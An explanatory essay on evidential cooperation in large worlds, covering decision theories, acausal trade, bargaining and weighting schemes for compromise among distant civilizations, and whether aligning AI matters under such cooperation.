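# Acausal cooperation with distant civilizations and the value of aligning AI

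## How civilizations that can never meet might cooperate

Evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL) is the proposal that an agent should benefit the values of other agents, including whole civilizations, that are too far away ever to interact with, provided their decisions correlate with its own. The reasoning is that an agent's choice to do this is evidence that the others do the same in return. In the long run, some successor will control the resources of Earth-originating civilization. It may well be an artificial intelligence, which may or may not pursue the values its creators would want it to pursue. This raises the question of whether the successor's alignment affects how much human values gain from distant cooperation.

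Oesterheld's *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* gave the first full statement of the idea in 2017, under the name "multiverse-wide superrationality". It is now usually called evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL). The Center on Long-Term Risk, where some of the work began, has a one-page *Overview* of the literature since then, which says that ECL is not currently a research priority at the center.

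### Most of the universe is out of reach

Space is expanding at an accelerating rate, and the farther away a galaxy is, the faster its distance from us grows. Past a certain point, light leaving Earth today will never reach it. Nothing travels faster than light, so nothing anyone does on Earth can affect anything there. Chi and Aldred (2024) note in their introduction to ECL, *Cooperating with aliens and AGIs*, that most of the universe lies beyond that point. A distant civilization is one that lies beyond it.

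Whether there are many such civilizations depends on cosmology. Space may be infinite, in which case Chi and Aldred expect infinitely many of them. According to eternal inflation, a popular account of the early universe, everything astronomers can see is inside one of a great many bubbles. On the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, the universe keeps splitting into parallel branches. Any one of these possibilities would be enough, but none is certain. Informal polls of physicists that Oesterheld cites put support for many-worlds between 10% and 50%. A finite universe, even one far larger than the part we can see, might hold too few civilizations, because estimates of how rarely intelligent life arises vary enormously.

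Oesterheld offers an argument for people who are unsure whether the universe contains many civilizations. If choices on Earth are evidence about choices elsewhere, they matter far more in a universe with many civilizations than in an otherwise empty one, so it makes sense to plan mainly for the first case. This reasoning works for someone who wants as much total good as possible, but it can reverse for someone who cares about the average welfare of everyone in existence, since one planet affects the average more when there are few others.

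Nobody can pay, threaten or persuade a civilization beyond causal reach. Ordinary cooperation relies on at least one of these, so the case for ECL starts instead with an old puzzle about rational choice.

### The dilemma between near-copies

The prisoner's dilemma is the standard model in game theory of how cooperation fails. In the version that Chi and Aldred use, an agent plays against an exact copy of herself. Each has two buttons. "Defect" adds $1 to the presser's own payoff, and "cooperate" adds $2 to the other player's. Neither sees what the other has chosen until both have pressed, they will never interact again, and each cares only about her own money. The agent's winnings are then:

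| | Copy cooperates | Copy defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | $2 | $0 |
| Agent defects | $3 | $1 |

Whatever the copy does, defecting pays the agent a dollar more. Yet two cooperators leave with $2 each and two defectors with $1.

Under causal decision theory, the value of an act depends only on what it causes. The agent's choice of button has no effect on the copy's choice, so she takes the extra dollar. The copy reasons the same way, and both end up with $1.

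Under evidential decision theory, the agent chooses the act she would most like to learn she had chosen. An exact copy of her in the same situation presses the same button she does. She would therefore expect $2 if she learned that she had cooperated and $1 if she learned that she had defected, so she cooperates.

Functional decision theory leads to the same button for a different reason. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, propose that an agent treat her decision as the output of a fixed procedure and ask which output would have the best results. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) summarizes this as "Choose the way you would like all instances of your decision function to behave." The copy runs the same procedure, so the agent considers only the outcomes in which the two buttons match. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the pair to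 two working calculators on opposite sides of the globe, which give the same answer to the same sum even though no signal passes between them.

The evidential and functional theories lead to different choices in the smoking lesion problem, which imagines that a lesion causes both a love of smoking and lung cancer, while smoking itself is harmless. Smoking would be evidence of the lesion, so on the textbook reading an evidential agent abstains, though she gains nothing by it. A functional agent smokes, because the lesion is not computing her decision. Critics of evidential reasoning often use such cases to argue that acting on correlations is a kind of superstition. Oesterheld replies that in the medical cases a third factor, a gene or a lesion, causes both the choice and the illness, whereas the choices of two similar reasoners correlate through the reasoning itself. He also doubts that a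 careful evidential agent would abstain, because once she understands why she is making her choice, it gives her little evidence about whether she will get cancer.

The functional theory also has a gap. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* points out that nobody can yet say, even in principle, how an agent could find out what depends on her decision function, and that this would probably first require a formal theory of logical causality. The gap matters little when she is cooperating with an exact copy of herself but a good deal when she is cooperating with an alien.

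Philosophers have not settled which theory is right. The usual test case is Newcomb's problem, in which an agent can take a closed box alone or take it together with an open box containing $1,000. A reliable predictor has put $1,000,000 in the closed box only if she foresaw that the agent would take it alone. David Lewis showed that this problem has the same structure as the dilemma between twins. In a survey of professional philosophers that Oesterheld cites, about 30% favored taking both boxes, as causal theory recommends, and about 20% favored taking only the closed one. Specialists in decision theory leaned further toward the causal answer. Experiments cannot settle the question either, because if the agent and her copy both cooperate and collect $2, a causal theorist will answer that the copy was going to cooperate anyway and that defecting would have paid $3.

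### When the other player is only similar

Exact copies are rare, so the argument has to survive some difference between the players. Oesterheld works out how much. Let *q* be the probability that the other player cooperates if the agent does, and *r* the probability that the other player cooperates if the agent defects. By the evidential standard, giving the other player a benefit *b* beats keeping a smaller reward *c* when

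*b* > *c* / (*q* − *r*).

Suppose each player is 80% likely to do what the other does. Then *q* − *r* is 0.6, so the benefit must be at least five thirds of the cost for cooperation to be worthwhile. Giving up one dollar so that the other player gets two meets this condition, because cooperating is worth $1.60 in expectation and defecting is worth $1.40. If the chance of a match drops below 75%, defecting is worth more.

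The gap between *q* and *r* measures acausal influence, the degree to which one agent's choice makes it more likely, as evidence or by logical connection, that another makes the same choice. Chi and Aldred describe this influence as declining in steps, from a near-copy wearing different shoes to an identical twin, a random human, a random alien, and finally any random intelligent being, including an AI.

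This kind of influence also depends on not already knowing what the others will do. Oesterheld imagines a player on her way to post her answer in a game with nineteen others. A postal worker whose predictions are almost always right tells her that eighteen of them will defect. Her own choice is now almost no evidence about theirs, so she no longer has a reason to cooperate. Some theorists would have her commit to cooperating before she hears the prediction. Oesterheld thinks the reasoning has few uses on Earth because people here usually know a fair amount about one another. But one's own decision may be some of the better evidence available about civilizations that nobody can observe.

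People do not seem to reason this way spontaneously. Douglas Hofstadter, who coined the term "superrationality" for cooperation through correlated decisions, put a dilemma of this kind to twenty acquaintances in 1983. Fourteen defected, and most of the six who cooperated gave other reasons.

Current AI models are more receptive. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues, 2026) had nine language models play a one-shot prisoner's dilemma and told each model how similar it was to its opponent, from 0 to 100%. When the prompt left similarity out, every model but the oldest, GPT-4o, defected essentially every time. When the prompt included a score, six of the nine always defected at 0% and always cooperated at 100%, reaching full cooperation somewhere between 60% and 80%. GPT 5.4 mini defected throughout, often reasoning that its opponent was a separate decision-maker. Claude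 Haiku 4.5 cooperated most at a score of 80%, where it did so 70% of the time, and never cooperated at higher scores. Each setting had only ten samples, and some models responded even to scores that were random noise. The experiment is therefore decent evidence that many models will act on a correlation they are told about, but it gives little evidence that they can tell whether the correlation is real.

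### Oesterheld's argument for ECL

Oesterheld begins with a larger version of the dilemma, adapted from Hofstadter. Twenty people who think alike each choose, without communicating, between cooperating, which adds $2 to everyone else's payoff, and defecting, which adds $5 to their own. Each receives $38 if all cooperate and $5 if all defect, while a lone defector would receive $43. He claims that agents scattered across a large universe face a dilemma with this structure, even though they have never heard of one another.

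In his own example, an agent cares only about reducing suffering and lives where little suffering remains. She can use her next batch of resources to reduce it a bit further, which is worth 1 unit to her, or to build a flourishing society full of art and science, which is worth 100 units to agents elsewhere who value such things. Somewhere else, an art lover faces the reverse choice in a world that is rich in interesting things but full of misery she could relieve with few resources. If the two reason alike, the first agent's decision to build the flourishing society is evidence that the second relieves the misery. Each then gets more of what she values than if both had worked only on their own causes.

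That conclusion holds only if the world is large, the agents' decisions are correlated, their values differ, and they care about what happens beyond their own surroundings.

In a large world, there are so many agents that even weak correlations between their choices can matter. Suppose that an agent's choice has no correlation with those of 99.99% of other agents, that the rest number a billion, and that her cooperating raises each one's chance of cooperating by one percentage point. She can then expect ten million more cooperators. If the small chances are mostly independent of one another, a large total effect is close to certain, so this differs from a gamble on a tiny chance of a huge prize. Similarly, someone who draws many balls from a box, each with a one-in-a-thousand chance of being blue, can count on getting some blue ones.

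The correlation between distant agents concerns an abstract choice, since their concrete options may have nothing in common. Each agent can promote other agents' values whenever that takes little sacrifice, or pursue only its own. An agent who thinks this through and decides to help gains evidence that others who think it through will also help. Her decision gives her no evidence about agents who have never considered the argument or who dismiss it, and Oesterheld allows cooperators to exclude those agents. She also cannot gain by exempting herself while expecting everyone else to cooperate, because the others would reason the same way and exempt themselves too.

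Differing values are necessary because agents who already want the same thing have nothing to exchange. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (Treutlein, 2023) develops a model in which no trade is possible if agents are certain that everyone else is of their own type. An agent's near-copies in other quantum branches are therefore poor trading partners. Their decisions are strongly correlated with the agent's, but they mostly want the same things already. ECL needs agents who decide alike and want different things. Oesterheld thinks there are plenty, because a decision theory is a method for pursuing goals and doesn't specify what the goals are. For example, twenty sadists playing for hours of torture would have the same reason to cooperate as twenty philanthropists playing for dollars.

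Chi and Aldred give a numerical example of how this premise interacts with correlation. Each of a million agents can either defect, producing $1 worth of what they value, or cooperate, producing $3 worth of value spread evenly over everybody's values. Ten thousand of the agents share the same values, and the other 990,000 want things these ten thousand are indifferent to. When one of the ten thousand chooses, she raises the probability that any other agent with her values makes the same choice by 0.002, and the probability that any agent with different values does so by 0.001. If she defects, she gains about $21 worth of what she values, nearly all of it from like-minded agents who also defect. If she cooperates, she gains about $30 worth, nearly all of it from agents with other values.

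Her influence over any single agent is minute, whether or not that agent shares her values. In a large enough population, only the ratio between the two kinds of influence matters, because their absolute size scales both totals equally. With these payoffs, cooperation is no longer worthwhile once her influence over agents with other values is less than about a third of her influence over agents who share hers. DiGiovanni (2025), in *Why Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds might not be action-guiding*, argues that the imbalance is plausibly large.

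Acausal cooperation requires both sides to care about what happens far away. *Implications of ECL* (Finnveden 2023) calls values "universe-wide" if large enough effects on distant places would dominate the choice between actions. A wish for less suffering anywhere is a natural candidate, unlike a wish for one's own comfort or the survival of one's own town. Distant agents can do nothing for someone without universe-wide values. Oesterheld imagines a species, the Namuhs, who are brilliant at decision theory but care only about other Namuhs, who cannot exist under the physics of this universe. Agents in this universe therefore cannot benefit them, however strongly the two sides' decisions are correlated.

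Even with all this in place, cooperation is worthwhile only if agents can form some idea of what others value, have the power to promote it, and give up less in doing so than the benefit is worth.

### Trade by correlation and trade by modeling

Acausal trade is any exchange of benefits between parties who cannot affect each other physically. ECL is one form of it, but the term more often refers to a different mechanism, in which each party models the other, perhaps with a full simulation, and cooperates only if the model predicts that the other cooperates. This resembles tit for tat, except that each party responds to a prediction of what the other does because it cannot observe it.

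The technical obstacle is an endless loop, because to predict the first party, the second must predict the first party's prediction of the second, and so on. Computer programs can avoid this loop. *Math for AI safety* (2026) describes programs that read each other's source code before playing a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. A program can search for a proof, up to some maximum length, that its opponent will cooperate, and cooperate if it finds one. By a version of Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, two such programs find the proofs and cooperate if the maximum length is large enough. Programs of this general kind can cooperate without checking that they are copies of each other, and a defector cannot exploit them. Researchers have since verified cooperation proofs of this sort by computer.

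Model-based trade requires detailed knowledge of one particular partner, but ECL requires only a rough idea of what similar agents tend to value. The cooperator relies on the correlation between her decisions and theirs. Oesterheld regards ECL as a special case of acausal trade in which the agents' similarity makes explicit modeling unnecessary. He therefore recommends it to present-day humans, while writers on model-based trade usually have superintelligent AIs in mind.

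An agent can have reason to help another that cannot repay the favor. Chi and Aldred describe three agents who reason alike. A can keep $1 or give B $4. B can keep $1 or give C $5. C can keep $2 or give A $7. No two of them can trade, because none can give anything back to her own benefactor. But if A gives, that is evidence that C gives too, and A would rather receive $7 than keep $1. Under ECL, an agent also gains nothing by only pretending to help, though a convincing pretense can work as well as real help when people trade face to face. Distant agents cannot see the pretense, and it is evidence that they are pretending too.

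### Aligned and misaligned successors

An aligned successor, whether human or AI, pursues the values its creators would endorse on reflection. A misaligned successor is an AI in control whose values differ greatly from what its creators intended. Both definitions compare a successor with its own creators, so human values are the standard only on Earth. If a distant species wants galaxies full of crystal lattices and builds an AI that fills galaxies with them, that AI is aligned. Finnveden defines alignment this way because an aligned AI shares the values of the species that built it, so benefiting one benefits the other. A misaligned AI adds new values to the universe that no evolved species chose. Finnveden also expects evolved aliens to think and make decisions more like humans than misaligned AIs do.

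Oesterheld thinks aligning AI on Earth still matters under ECL, because an AI's original values help determine the compromise among all the cooperators' values. If there are *m* equally powerful civilizations, each one shifts the goals of all *m* AIs by 1/*m* when it chooses its own AI's values, which adds up to as much as full control over a single AI. He is responding to the argument that alignment is superfluous because every AI with a suitable decision theory ends up serving the same compromise, so an AI that began by wanting paperclips will act much like one that began with human values. He is not certain, and leaves open that some version of this argument might succeed.

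Someone who rejects every non-causal decision theory can ignore the question. On that view, no choice made on Earth has any bearing on what distant civilizations do, and a cooperative successor would be giving resources away. A causal decision theorist might still commit to cooperating with copies made of her later, since her commitment would cause theirs, but this reasoning doesn't apply to civilizations that arose independently. A person who cares only about what happens on Earth, or within reach of it, can also ignore the question, whatever her decision theory.

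Partial doubt about non-causal decision theories is a weaker reason to dismiss the argument, because if the theories are correct, a decision bears on a vast number of places at once. They can therefore matter even to someone who thinks they are probably wrong. The argument can also apply to people with local attachments. Finnveden suspects that most people's values are a mixture with some universe-wide component, and ECL would then be advice about what to bargain for on behalf of that component.

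## What there is to gain and how it would be divided

Distant civilizations cannot ship anything to one another, so one can help another only by using some of its own resources, in its own region, on things the other values. Both gain only if each values the help it receives more than what it gives up to help the other.

### Where the gains come from

Many values have diminishing returns, meaning that each additional unit of a good adds less than the one before. Nguyen and Aldred, in *Cooperating with aliens and distant AGIs*, note that returns may diminish within the region a civilization can reach but not across regions. For example, a civilization may place little value on a thousandth great library in its own galaxy but full value on the first one in a galaxy far beyond its reach.

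Suppose that two civilizations have 100 units of resources each, and that the value each gets from a region is the square root of the resources spent on its values there. A civilization that spends everything on its own values gets 10. If each instead spends half its resources on the other's values, each gets about 7 from each region, or 14 in total. Both gain from the same total resources because returns diminish within a region, so 50 units in each of two regions produce more value than 100 units in one.

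Diminishing returns also let a civilization do small favors while giving up little. If the first civilization gives up one unit, the value it gets from its own region falls from 10 to about 9.95, while the other side gets 1 instead of 0. Treutlein makes the more general point that if a party has been pursuing only its own values and its options vary smoothly, it loses nothing at the margin when it starts to benefit someone else. The economist Robin Hanson has called this "marginal charity".

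Distant civilizations can also benefit from comparative advantage, since they differ in their skills and surroundings, and a resource that is nearly useless for one set of values may be ideal for another. But agents tend to serve their own values better than a stranger's, because they know them best, and this works against trade. Oesterheld doubts that this matters much at present, since most goals initially require the same means, such as money and political influence. The same resources can also serve more than one goal. For example, a society can be both happy and virtuous, which pleases those who care about either.

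The people who control a universe may also not be the ones who care most about it. Oesterheld imagines a man named Luca who thinks no ordinary computation can be conscious, so he cares nothing about universes that run like computer programs. Their inhabitants may well care about his universe, and he has found ways to please them in it while giving up very little. They can never repay him, because he is indifferent to everything they control, but under ECL he still has a reason to help them. If two civilizations each cared mainly about the universe the other controls, both would gain if each ran its own for the other's benefit.

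With some pairs of values, trade cannot benefit both sides. In another of Oesterheld's examples, a queen wants only paperclips and a king in a different universe wants only staples, and each has a hundred tons of steel. If a ton always makes the same number of either, neither can gain from an exchange unless the other loses. If production becomes more efficient with scale, splitting the steel leaves both of them worse off than if each had made only one product. Oesterheld expects pure conflicts of this kind to be rare.

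### When an even compromise pays

Rounded off, the square-root example gives each civilization two options. It can produce 10 for its own values and 0 for the other side's, or it can compromise and produce 7 for each. Let there be equally many civilizations of the two types, and let *c* be an agent's influence over one of the other type, as a fraction of her influence over one of her own type. If she pursues only her own values, she gets 10 for each unit of influence over her own type. If she compromises, she gets 7 from her own type and 7*c* from the other. Compromise is better when

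7 + 7*c* > 10, or *c* > 3/7.

If she has equal influence over both types, compromising is worth 14, compared with 10 for keeping to her own values. If her influence over the other type is half as strong, compromising is worth 10.5. If it is a third as strong, compromising is worth about 9.3, so she should keep to her own values. The break-even point is therefore between a third and a half, and it halves if the other type is twice as common. It also depends on the payoffs, which is why it was about a third in the previous section's million-agent example. It is disputed whether anyone has enough influence over agents with other values to make compromising worthwhile.

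The calculation leaves out the agent's own sacrifice, which is negligible only when there are many other players. Treutlein illustrates this with a dilemma in which a cooperator produces 2 for each of two types and a defector produces 3 for her own type alone. Players of the same type always act alike. Suppose there is one other player, who is equally likely to be of either type. Even if the two types' choices match perfectly, cooperating yields an expected 4 for the agent's type and defecting yields 4.5, because the agent is certain to make her own sacrifice but has only an even chance of facing a player of the other type. With ten other players, cooperating yields 22 and defecting 18.

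The 3/7 threshold also applies only when the choice is between an even split and no compromise. With square-root returns, an agent whose relative influence is one third would lose if both sides gave away half of their resources, but she would gain about 5% if both gave away a tenth. So when returns diminish smoothly, weak influence makes the best deal smaller but does not rule out a deal.

### Players who know only their own type

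So far there have been two types with known payoffs. Treutlein generalizes this using John Harsanyi's theory of games in which players are unsure of one another's aims. Each player is a universe containing one civilization, whose type determines what it values and how much it can do for every type's values, including its own. Every player knows the prior probability of each combination of types, but observes only its own type and has to infer what the other universes contain.

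Let *p*(*s* | *t*) be the probability that a player of type *t* assigns to any other player being of type *s*, and let *u*(*s*, *t*) be the value that a player of type *s* produces for type *t*. With *n* players, a player of type *t* expects to receive

*u*(*t*, *t*) + (*n* − 1) × Σ *p*(*s* | *t*) × *u*(*s*, *t*),

where the sum runs over all types. The term in front is what she does for herself, and in a vast universe it hardly counts. A compromise therefore benefits her type if the gains from other types, weighted by how probable she thinks they are, exceed the losses from her own type's compromising, weighted in the same way. In the example with 10s and 7s, the probability of the other type must be more than 3/7 of the probability of her own.

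This condition has the same form as the one for influence. Treutlein shows why by adding players who don't reason evidentially and whose choices are independent of the cooperators'. When there are many players, adding them has the same effect as lowering the probability of the types that contain few cooperators. A type that exists everywhere but rarely cooperates is therefore worth no more as a partner than a rare type that always cooperates.

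How quickly the gains shrink depends on the returns to resources. Treutlein compares square-root returns with logarithmic ones, under which every doubling of resources adds the same amount of value. For two equally endowed types, his formulas imply the following gains over going it alone:

| Probability that another player shares one's values | Square-root returns | Logarithmic returns, 100 units | Logarithmic returns, 1 billion units |
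|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 41% | 70% | 93% |
| 75% | 5% | 17% | 30% |
| 90% | 0.6% | 3% | 9% |

With square-root returns, the gains fall roughly with the square of the other type's probability. Stuart Armstrong noticed this earlier in work on acausal trade and called it a "double decrease", because as the other side becomes less likely to exist, each party gives less and is also less likely to receive anything. Logarithmic returns soften the effect. Someone with a billion units of resources can give away half and lose only about 3% of the value she produces for herself. Eric Drexler uses the word "Paretotopia" for such a situation, in which reaching a deal matters far more than getting a larger share of it. ECL therefore offers much more to agents whose values a modest part of a universe could nearly satisfy than to agents who want every last galaxy.

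These results assume that what happens in one universe doesn't change how much events in another are worth. That fits a total utilitarian, who adds up welfare wherever it occurs, but not someone who cares about average welfare or who cares only that a theorem is proved at least once. Treutlein also assumes finitely many players who start from the same probabilities. He calls the shared starting point unrealistic and is unsure how much of ECL would still hold without it.

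### Agreeing without talking

When civilizations differ in resources and tastes, there is no obvious way to split the gains evenly. In an example that Treutlein adapts from Armstrong, Alice has 10 units of resources and Bob has 5. Alice's value rises in proportion to what the two of them spend on her. Bob's returns diminish, so *x* units spent on him by either person are worth √(2*x*) to him. If each spends everything on themselves, Alice gets 10 and Bob gets about 3.2. Many other divisions would be better for both, but Alice prefers some of these and Bob prefers others, and they can't discuss which to choose.

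Economists call this a bargaining problem. In 1950, John Nash proposed choosing the outcome that maximizes the product of the parties' gains, each measured from what that party would get without an agreement. Under his solution, Alice and Bob each spend about 1.85 units on Bob and the rest on Alice. Alice ends up with 11.3 and Bob with about 3.8. Alice gives Bob less than a fifth of her resources, while he gives her nearly two thirds of his, and both are better off. Alice's returns never diminish, so a trade can benefit both sides even when only one has diminishing returns.

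Cooperators in ECL don't bargain with each other, but they still have to settle on an outcome. Distant strangers might also find a simple rule if there are good arguments for it, and Treutlein thinks the Nash bargaining solution could be such a rule. It never leaves anyone worse off than without an agreement, it wastes no possible gains, and it doesn't depend on the units used to express anyone's values. It is also the outcome of a standard bargaining model in which impatient parties take turns making offers.

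The best-known alternative to Nash's bargaining solution, the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, gives each party the same fraction of the most it could have gained. Treutlein objects that this treats two players with identical values as though they were one. If three players share a surplus and two of them want the same thing, the pair gets half the surplus under Kalai–Smorodinsky and about two thirds under Nash. He also notes that Google Scholar finds more than ten times as many papers on Nash's solution. This is weak evidence about what aliens would choose, and Treutlein concedes that the difference may exist because Nash is more famous and published first.

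Treutlein then asks whether agents could rationally stick to such an outcome. A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices from which nobody gains by departing alone. In this model, the only Nash equilibrium is for all players to pursue their own values, since no player's choice affects any other's. Treutlein therefore uses the dependency equilibrium, a concept from the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn. In a dependency equilibrium, the players share a belief about how their choices are correlated, and every action they actually take has the highest expected value given that belief. Mutual cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma is a dependency equilibrium if both players believe that their choices will match.

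Treutlein proves that any outcome at least as good for every type as the Nash equilibrium is a dependency equilibrium. The Nash bargaining solution qualifies, but so does every other division that leaves everyone better off, so the concept does little to narrow the choice. His proof assumes each player believes that if she departs from the agreed action in any way, all the others will go back to pursuing their own values. Anyone who believed this would stick to the deal, but the theorem doesn't show that the belief is justified. Treutlein leaves open whether an agent can justifiably infer that if she picks the Nash solution, others probably will too. If the players' choices are independent, the only equilibrium is the one in which each pursues her own values.

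### What happens without a deal

The Nash solution measures gains from a default, which normally takes effect when talks break down. ECL has no such moment. The natural default is for everyone to pursue her own values. Nash later proposed a different one, in which each party threatens whatever fallback most improves her bargaining position, even if carrying it out would hurt her. In one of Treutlein's examples, bargaining from these threats leaves one player with 2.75, when she would have had 3 if both sides had just pursued their own interests. He doubts that threats should count in ECL, where nobody issues any, but he leaves the question open.

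Cooperators also don't need unanimous consent, since some of them could compromise among themselves and ignore the rest. It therefore matters whether a division is stable, meaning that no group could do better for all its members by breaking away. The Nash solution can be unstable. Treutlein describes three players, A, B and C, who each get 3 if they all pursue only their own values. A and B can raise each other to 5. They are also good at helping C, who can do little for them in return. The Nash solution gives A and B about 4.3 each and C about 5.7, so A and B would rather leave C out.

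Whether any stable division exists depends on what outsiders do when a group breaks away. Treutlein proves that one always exists if values add up across universes and a group considering a split expects outsiders to choose whichever of their own efficient compromises is worst for it. If outsiders pursue their own values instead, there may be no stable division. In his example, A and B get 5 each by default and C gets 15, because C likes what A and B do for themselves. If A and B both switch to a goal they share, they get 8 each and C gets 5. No available outcome gives A and B 8 each and C 15, so A and B would abandon any agreement that protects C's 15.

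Treutlein takes this as a strong argument against using the selfish outcome as the default. He suggests that a party's default be the best she can secure when the others are free to form any efficient compromise without her. C's default is then 5, and she can no longer demand compensation for a windfall she had no power to protect. This default involves no threats, and he offers it as one that leads to stable solutions. It would also mean that ECL can leave a civilization worse off than if nobody had thought of it.

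### One set of weights for everyone

Oesterheld had earlier proposed that cooperators agree on a goal instead of an outcome. They would all adopt a single compromise utility function, and each would maximize it with the resources she controls. If every party's values add up across universes, the compromise function does too, so each party can maximize it without knowing what the others are doing.

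A theorem that goes back to Harsanyi limits the form this function can take. Suppose that whenever every party likes one plan at least as much as another, the compromise ranks it at least as high. The compromise must then be a weighted sum of the parties' utility functions:

*u*\* = λ₁*u*₁ + λ₂*u*₂ + … + λₙ*u*ₙ.

This condition doesn't fix the weights. Even a sum that puts all the weight on one's own values satisfies it. Oesterheld argues against favoring one's own values. Suppose two parties in symmetrical positions each sometimes have to choose between a benefit for themselves and a slightly larger one for the other. If both favor their own values, both will turn down some of the larger benefits, and each will end up with less than if neither had done so. Treutlein proves that where options vary smoothly, parties who maximize differently weighted sums always miss possible gains. This is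 why Alice and Bob spend the same amount on Bob. If they spent different amounts, they could adjust their spending in opposite directions and both gain.

Choosing the weights is harder, because utility has no natural unit. Multiplying all of someone's utilities by a hundred leaves her preferences unchanged but gives her a hundred times the weight in a simple sum. A common remedy is to rescale each person's utilities so that her worst outcome counts as 0 and her best as 1. Oesterheld points out that a millionaire who compromises with a beggar on these terms would devote half her resources to the beggar's wishes and get little back. The method also disadvantages anyone whose best outcome is almost never attainable, because nearly everything that can happen then counts as close to 0 for her.

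A more promising method, which Oesterheld recommends for further study, scales utilities by how much they vary across the available options. Under certain assumptions, this gives every party the same voting power. Treutlein shows that it can still fail, using an example in which two players each get 0 if they both do what is best for themselves. The rescaled sum favors an outcome that gives one player 3 and the other −1, so the second player has no reason to take part. Treutlein therefore recommends first choosing the outcome, using a bargaining solution that guarantees everyone a gain, and then deriving the weights from that outcome.

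Oesterheld's criterion is that everyone should expect the same gain from the compromise. He admits that this is incomplete, since it leaves open what to measure the gain against and whether values with more resources behind them should get more. The right division can also change as the parties learn more. In one of his examples, two agents will each control half the output of a cake machine, and each can either keep her half or send it to the other, who receives 20% more than was sent. One likes strawberry twice as much as vanilla, and the other has the opposite taste. Before they know which flavor the machine makes, the best plan is to give all the cake to whoever likes it more. If the flavors are equally likely, this is worth 2.2 to each agent on average, compared with 1.5 if both keep their own. If they then learn that the machine makes vanilla, the strawberry lover would do better to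 back out. Oesterheld concludes that cooperators should commit to how much weight each party's values get before they learn whom the weights favor.

### Guessing what strangers want

Even perfect weights for each civilization's values are of little use to someone who doesn't know what those values are. Oesterheld considers Eliezer Yudkowsky's worry that human values are fragile, so that a future shaped by a slightly wrong version of them could be nearly worthless. If alien values are also fragile, a civilization that misses one small part of them might do the aliens no good at all.

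He thinks the danger is smaller here, because the helper needs to benefit only some cooperators, not one particular target. How much this helps depends on how values are distributed. If they form small clusters with empty space between them, a helper who gets the values slightly wrong benefits nobody, but if they fill a continuous region, the helper still benefits someone with slightly different values from the intended agent. He suspects that the gaps tend to be filled, since many of the differences between, say, two religions are historical accidents that would have turned out differently elsewhere. Uncertainty also limits how much a value system can affect a decision, whatever its weight, because an agent who can't tell which of two actions would better serve those values has no reason to change its choice for their sake.

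For now, the guesses have to be broad. *Cooperating with aliens and distant AGIs* gives the example that agents who think about ECL probably prefer more resources to fewer, and would therefore welcome more opportunities for trade. The paper predicts much better guesses later on. Oesterheld suggests some rules of thumb that require even less knowledge. A cooperator should prefer projects that serve many values at once. When a choice matters far more to another widespread set of values than to her own, she should let those values decide it. Where cooperators are evenly divided on an issue, neither side should put resources into it, because their efforts would cancel out.

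Guesses about what others would want on reflection are especially prone to bias. Oesterheld, who prioritizes preventing suffering, admits he is tempted to assume that committed environmentalists would favor intervening in nature if they had thought harder about wild animal suffering. An environmentalist could just as easily assume that Oesterheld would want nature left alone if he had spent more time contemplating its beauty. An agent who corrects others' values in this way has evidence that distant agents are doing the same to hers.

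## Whether our choices are evidence about agents with other values

A fair compromise benefits a cooperator only if her choice is evidence about agents with different values. If her choice is evidence only about near-copies who share her values, she has no reason to think that anyone is helping hers in return. In the example with 10s and 7s, compromise benefits her only if her influence over the other type is more than 3/7 of her influence over her own.

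Nobody knows the ratio. Finnveden guesses at it in *How ECL changes the value of interventions that broadly benefit distant civilizations*, but most of the debate is about how much two minds must have in common before one's decision is evidence about the other's.

### The case for correlation across values

Oesterheld is optimistic because he thinks agents with very different goals can share a decision theory. He considers the objection that rational agents might all end up with the same goals. Some moral realists think there are moral facts that any rational agent who looks into morality will eventually accept. If agents who made good decisions also accepted these facts, everyone who practiced ECL would want the same things and would have nothing to trade. Oesterheld answers that several decision theories lead to ECL, so its practitioners need not even share a decision theory. He also points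 to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Brian Tomasik, two writers who both reject purely causal decision theory but have significantly different values.

Two humans of the same era are a small sample. The example also shows only that people can agree about decision theory while disagreeing about values, not that one person's choice is evidence about the other's. Oesterheld allows that values and decision methods may be correlated in practice, but he thinks the correlation is very unlikely to be strong enough to matter much. He leaves open whether cooperators would form clusters based on how strongly they correlate with each other, and notes that this would be especially relevant if agents with the same values correlate most.

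Some of the support for correlation across values is statistical. Suppose someone thinks that 0.1% of evolved agents who have considered ECL cooperate, and then learns that a randomly chosen one does. Oesterheld argues that she should raise her estimate, if only slightly. If she held her original estimate as firmly as if she had seen one cooperator in a thousand cases, another cooperator would raise it to about 0.2%. Among a billion such agents, she should then expect about a million more cooperators than before, and the calculation doesn't restrict them to one set of values.

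Oesterheld uses this thought experiment to argue against the worry that choices are negatively correlated, so that cooperating is evidence that distant agents are less likely to cooperate. Negative correlation is also mathematically limited. If A always does the opposite of B, and B the opposite of C, then A and C always match, so the members of a large group can't all be opposed to one another. In a group of *n* agents who each either cooperate or defect, the average member's covariances with all the others (a measure of how much their choices vary together) must add up to at least −1/4, but can add up to as much as (*n* − 1)/4.

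A person's own decision isn't a random draw, which is a problem for the statistical argument. She knows a good deal about why she made it, and Oesterheld himself stresses that an act done for one particular reason is no evidence about agents who lack that reason. He imagines seeing Anna injure her right arm and bandage it. We can see that she bandaged it because it was injured, so when Bob later injures his left arm, we expect him to bandage that arm rather than his right arm or Anna's.

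An agent's choice to cooperate may be evidence about very different minds if she cooperates because correlated agents can all gain from it, but it may be evidence only about those who share her values if those values are part of her reason. Oesterheld knows of no simple rule for choosing the right description of her reasons. He compares the difficulty to a familiar one in Kant's ethics, which tests an action by the maxim behind it even though nobody knows precisely how to identify that maxim.

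### Shared origins and shared values

Jim Buhler accepts ECL in theory but denies that it should change what any human does in practice. In *Why I think ECL shouldn't make you update your cause prio* (2023), he calls two agents "decision-entangled" if one's decision is evidence about the other's. He argues that this requires the agents to have compatible decision theories, to have come across compatible evidence, and to process information similarly enough to reach the same beliefs about whether they are entangled.

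When two agents meet these conditions, Buhler thinks the most likely explanation is a shared origin, such as similar genes, experiences or architecture. These origins also shape an agent's values, so the agents entangled with a given person are not a representative sample of everyone who practices ECL. He expects them either to roughly share that person's values or to have values that person can hardly predict.

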